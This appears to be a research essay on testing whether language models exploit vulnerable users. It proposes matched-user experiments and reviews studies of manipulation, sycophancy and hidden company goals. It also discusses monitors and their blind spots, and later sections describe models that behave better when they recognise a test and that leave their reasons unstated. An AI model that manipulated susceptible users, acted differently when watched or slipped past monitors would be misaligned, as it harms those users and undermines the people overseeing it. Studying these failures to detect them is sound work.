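1. Choose a question that experts can answer and that leads to a decision, such as whether to move a pension into a particular fund.
2. Write two versions of the conversation that differ in a single fact about the user. To vary expertise, one user has never dealt with a pension and the other has managed several. To vary belief, one hopes the fund is good and the other doubts it. To vary susceptibility, one usually does what the assistant suggests and the other checks everything. Some versions should only hint at the fact, so that the model has to infer it.
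3. Collect many answers to each version, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
4. Have experts score the accuracy of each answer without knowing which user it was for.
5. Recruit real people of both kinds. Randomly give each person either an answer written for someone like them or an answer written for the other kind of user, and ask for a rating straight away.
6. Measure the outcome some weeks later, for example by whether the person made the right decision. Then explain the adaptation and ask whether they endorse it.

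The swap in the fifth step is necessary because some people do worse whatever the model writes. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without telling the models anything about the user. Another language model rated the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. The rating was about 5 when the rater had no information about the user, but only 3 for the same advice when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and a chronic illness. The ratings were not formally checked against human experts, so their exact size means little. But the models that gave the advice could not have been targeting anyone, because they had no information about the user. The advice was less safe for vulnerable users because it did not take account of their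 circumstances.

To separate this from exploitation, researchers would compare two answers within the same group. Let $A(z,k)$ be the average approval when users of kind *z* read answers written for users of kind *k*, and let $O(z,k)$ be their average outcome. For susceptible users *s* and other users *n*, the effects of the adaptation are

$$\Delta A=A(s,s)-A(s,n),\qquad \Delta O=O(s,s)-O(s,n)$$

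If approval rises and outcomes fall ($\Delta A>0$ and $\Delta O<0$), the model is exploiting susceptible users. If both rise, the adaptation helps them. If both fall, the model is probably adapting badly, and training on approval would tend to correct it.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. All the readers in it are novices, who count here as the susceptible group because they cannot check the answer. The two models write equally good answers for experts.

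| Answer the novices read | Accurate | Users who approve | Right decision a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for an expert, by either model | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Written for a novice, by model A | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Written for a novice, by model B | 55% | 80% | 40% |

Novices like how both models adapt to them. Model A's adaptation raises the share of right decisions by 10 percentage points, while model B's lowers it by 30. A developer that looked only at approval would choose model B. Checking whether the model's statements were accurate would be enough to reject model B here, but not if it had misled novices with true statements, such as a list of the fund's best years.

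### Why averages hide rare targets

Suppose that only 2% of users are susceptible, that a new model lowers their share of right decisions by 30 points, and that it raises everyone else's by 1 point. The average change is

$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 30=+0.38$$

The model therefore looks slightly better overall, even though it seriously harms one user in fifty. Standard tests missed this kind of targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

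A random sample may not include any of these users. The chance that *n* randomly drawn users include at least one susceptible user is

$$1-0.98^{n}$$

which first reaches 95% at *n* = 149. If susceptible users were as rare as the severely vulnerable users in Sharma and colleagues' data, about one conversation in 300, the test would need 898 users.

Researchers would need about 42 susceptible users for each version of the answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in right decisions from 70% to 40%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 2% of users are susceptible, finding those 84 people by random sampling would take about 4,200 participants. Recruiting susceptible people deliberately is much cheaper. But if they made up half of the sample, a plain average would give them 25 times their real weight, so researchers should report results for susceptible and other users separately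 and reweight them only when estimating the effect on all users.

To recruit susceptible people deliberately, researchers need a way to identify them in advance. A questionnaire may not be enough. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance changed with the framing of a message, such as an appeal to authority or urgency, even when the task was comparable, and concluded that susceptibility is not necessarily a fixed trait. Someone who resists flattery about their writing may still accept it about their marriage, so researchers should screen people with a task close to the one in the test. The study also found that effects persisted after a week, which is a good reason to measure outcomes later.

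Tests with written prompts can include as many susceptible users as the researchers like, but the prompts have to contain the cues the model responds to. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the only cue was the user's favourite colour, so a tester who varied only loneliness, debt and age would have missed it. Long, realistic conversation histories reduce this risk because they contain many accidental cues along with the intended ones.

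### What existing tests measure

Two well-known benchmarks use prompts that are not matched by user. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative design, such as favouring the developer's products or pretending to be the user's friend. Across 14 models, 48% of responses contained the targeted behaviour. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 79% for "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it. Because the prompts were designed to cause trouble, these rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter the behaviours.

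*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the ELEPHANT benchmark of sycophancy to compare eight models with human advisers on real requests for personal advice. The models comforted the user without criticism in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for the human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. In posts where online commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 42% of the time. The human comparison helps to show when comfort is excessive. But each post describes a different person with a different problem, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would treat two people with the same problem differently.

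*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play users with assigned personalities and psychological vulnerabilities in 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of 13 models. Judges scored the models on 15 manipulative strategies and the simulated users on how well they resisted. Resistance was lower where manipulation was stronger (correlation −0.89). However, GPT-4o was both the user and the automatic judge, so part of this correlation may come from its learned assumptions about how manipulation affects people. The vulnerabilities also changed along with the scenario, so it is impossible to tell whether a model manipulated a user because of the vulnerability or because of the situation.

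Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how a model influenced people's decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, and others read fixed arguments. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the rest, they gave it the goal without specifying tactics and told it not to deceive.

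In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained manipulative tactics when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Yet people's beliefs and choices often differed little between the two versions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change towards the position the model promoted. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Testing on simulated participants would also have been misleading, because the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

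The model's effects varied greatly by subject, and were largest on investment decisions and smallest on supplements. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers did not compare vulnerable participants with others, and leave studying the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

Other experiments found that approval can rise, or stay high, while outcomes get worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that did or did not affirm their actions. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how participants' answers differed when the AI was sycophantic.

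| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |

Adjusting for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. This looks like a weakness that most people share, and a test for targeting should be able to distinguish it from harm confined to a few. The outcome is also only what participants said they intended to do, and repairing a relationship isn't always good for the user. Someone deciding whether to leave a controlling partner might be better off without the urge to apologise.

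In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser that had a hidden objective in some conditions. According to Jiang and colleagues, hidden objectives multiplied the odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, and participants still rated the advisers helpful.

Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations for signs that harm had already happened. They found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, while those with regretted actions had a much lower share. Users can evidently penalise harm once they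 notice it. Ratings collected a month later might therefore be a safer training signal than immediate ones, though they would still miss harm that users never recognise.

Users who were more vulnerable also had more conversations with the potential for this kind of harm. People in crisis bring different problems to a chatbot and ask for different things, so this pattern isn't evidence of targeting. Testing whether Claude treats them differently would require matched conversations.

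### Tests that vary the user

Some tests keep the question fixed and change the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. *Who's Asking?* (2025) similarly varied descriptions of the person asking and found that they can change a model's answers to factual questions. Both tests measured only the answers, so a less accurate answer to a less educated user could be exploitation or a failure that the user would also have disliked.

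Jiang and colleagues come closest to a matched-user test of manipulation. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, such as an airline customer's choice between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. They sampled each model's recommendation 20 times and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the company's goal and added one sentence to the customer's message. Half of the customers disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the other half stated the opposite.

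Two language models labelled a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, to decide at once or to stop asking others. The measure of targeting is

$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal},\text{vul}}-e_{\text{none},\text{vul}})-(e_{\text{goal},\text{control}}-e_{\text{none},\text{control}})$$

where *e* is the share of exploitative replies with or without a company goal, for vulnerable customers or their matched controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal raises this share from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 2% to 9% when it isn't. Targeting is then 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the controls removes the extra pressure that the goal puts on everybody.

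Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option and 12 targeted distress or financial strain. Targeting averaged 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 points for financial strain across the nine open models, compared with 19.4 and 21.6 points for the newest Gemini model in the study. The models usually told distressed customers that the option would bring relief and told poorer customers that its cost was a saving or an investment. The behaviour is avoidable, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it much more often, but exploited financial strain less than financial comfort.

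The rate of exploitative replies was 3.4 points lower for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who said they did. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a reply counted as exploitative only if it used the disclosure to press the customer. A model that gave a novice a confident wrong answer without mentioning their inexperience would have passed. The matched-user test would catch this because it scores accuracy and outcomes as well as tactics.

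The study also measured what assistants wrote, not what customers did, and every conversation lasted a single turn. The manipulation came from the company's instructions, so the results don't show whether training taught the models to exploit anyone. Researchers could test this with the same formula by replacing the two sets of instructions with two checkpoints, one from before training on user approval and one from after. A positive value would mean that training had increased exploitation more for vulnerable users than for their matched controls.

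The table compares what the main tests vary and measure.

| Test | What varies about the user | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues, DarkBench | Nothing | Manipulative responses |
| Cheng, Yu and colleagues, ELEPHANT | Person and problem together | Sycophantic responses |
| Yue and colleagues, CogManip | Vulnerability and scenario together | Tactics, simulated resistance |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Country | Tactics, beliefs, small financial choices, ratings of the model |
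| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Nothing by design | Intentions, approval |
| Kempermann and colleagues | Vulnerability, in the judge's instructions | Estimated safety |
| Jiang and colleagues | Distress, money, knowledge, isolation | Exploitative responses |

A full test would combine Jiang and colleagues' matched messages with Akbulut and colleagues' real participants, and record both approval and later outcomes for each participant. The pieces of this test already exist, but researchers have not yet put them together.

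### Monitoring models in use

No test before release can cover every kind of user, so developers may also want to monitor real conversations. Choi and colleagues suggest that reading user models from activations could be used to show people what a language model has inferred about them, and to block personalisation based on information they did not choose to disclose.

Current readouts are too inaccurate to rely on for this. Choi and colleagues' decoder did poorly even at identifying users' gender from real conversations, and nobody has shown that a decoder can reliably identify traits such as loneliness or gullibility. The rarer the trait, the larger the share of false warnings. Suppose a readout correctly flagged 90% of susceptible users and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, which would be far better than any readout so far. If 2% of users were susceptible, it would flag 18 susceptible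 users and 98 others in every 1,000, so about 84% of its warnings would be false.

Even a correct warning wouldn't show exploitation, because a model may recognise that someone is vulnerable and take more care with them. In their second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each request, choosing either facts that people said they would be likely to disclose or facts that professionals thought relevant to safety. With either set of facts, the advice was still less safe for vulnerable users than it had seemed to a judge who knew nothing about them. A ban on inferring vulnerability could therefore leave these users with advice that doesn't fit their circumstances.

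A readout would be better used to trigger a comparison. When it flags a user as a novice, the developer could steer the model's representation of the user to "expert", generate a second answer in the background and check whether the novice's answer is less accurate. This would be a small matched-user test on a real conversation. However, steering one trait often changes others, as it did in Holmov and colleagues' experiments, so any difference in accuracy might have another cause. The test would also miss a model that relies on a proxy for susceptibility, such as a favourite colour.

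Outsiders can sometimes detect exploitation from a model's text, even though they can't read its activations. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to distinguish exploitative sales pressure from ordinary sales pressure, using only replies from open models. The best one was right 79% of the time when given the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked about as well on replies from GPT and Gemini models, which were not in its training data. General-purpose language models used as judges averaged at most 62%, so developers have reason to be cautious about relying on such judges without training them for the task.

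The detectors were weakest on replies to vulnerable customers, where detection matters most. With the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to the controls. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting someone and exploiting them take many of the same words. When a kind of vulnerability was absent from the detectors' training, the chance that they scored an exploitative reply above an ordinary one fell from 84% to 73%, so a monitor trained on debt and anxiety might easily miss the exploitation of grief.

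### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with real users. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied gives some reason to expect this, because its honesty depended on what it had learned about graders. A model that can infer a user's expertise from a few messages may also be able to infer that the user is testing it.

Matching users doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. If it recognises the test in both versions of a conversation, it will behave well in both and the difference will be zero. It could also recognise the test in only one version, because a sentence such as "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with" may look like part of a safety test while its cheerful opposite looks ordinary. The model would then take special care with the vulnerable user, and the result would suggest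 that it protects such people in general. GPT-5.4-mini's negative score for financial strain could come from real restraint or from recognising the test, and the experiment can't show which.

Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test would help only when the model writes such thoughts down, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely mentioned the users whose identity affected its behaviour. A more reliable approach is to take real conversations, with the users' consent, and change one detail about the user. Developers could then compare the rate of exploitation in the test with the rate a monitor finds among similar users in ordinary conversations. A much higher rate in ordinary conversations would suggest that the model had detected the test, or that the test lacked the cues that lead to exploitation.

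### Legal and company thresholds

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion, and a user's approval is not in itself a defence.

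A matched-user test could supply evidence of distortion by showing that people choose differently when they read the answer written for someone like them. Significant harm is much harder to show by experiment because researchers can't ethically cause it, so Akbulut and colleagues used small losses as a stand-in. The list of vulnerabilities fits financial strain well, but it may not cover a weakness for flattery or ignorance of pensions. If it doesn't, a regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

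The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models under the Act also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues note. Developers' own frameworks set their thresholds at a larger scale. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through other policies. In these versions, neither framework required the developer to show that its model treats susceptible users as well as everyone else. A model that exploited 2% of its users could have almost no effect on average beliefs and so stay well below such a threshold.
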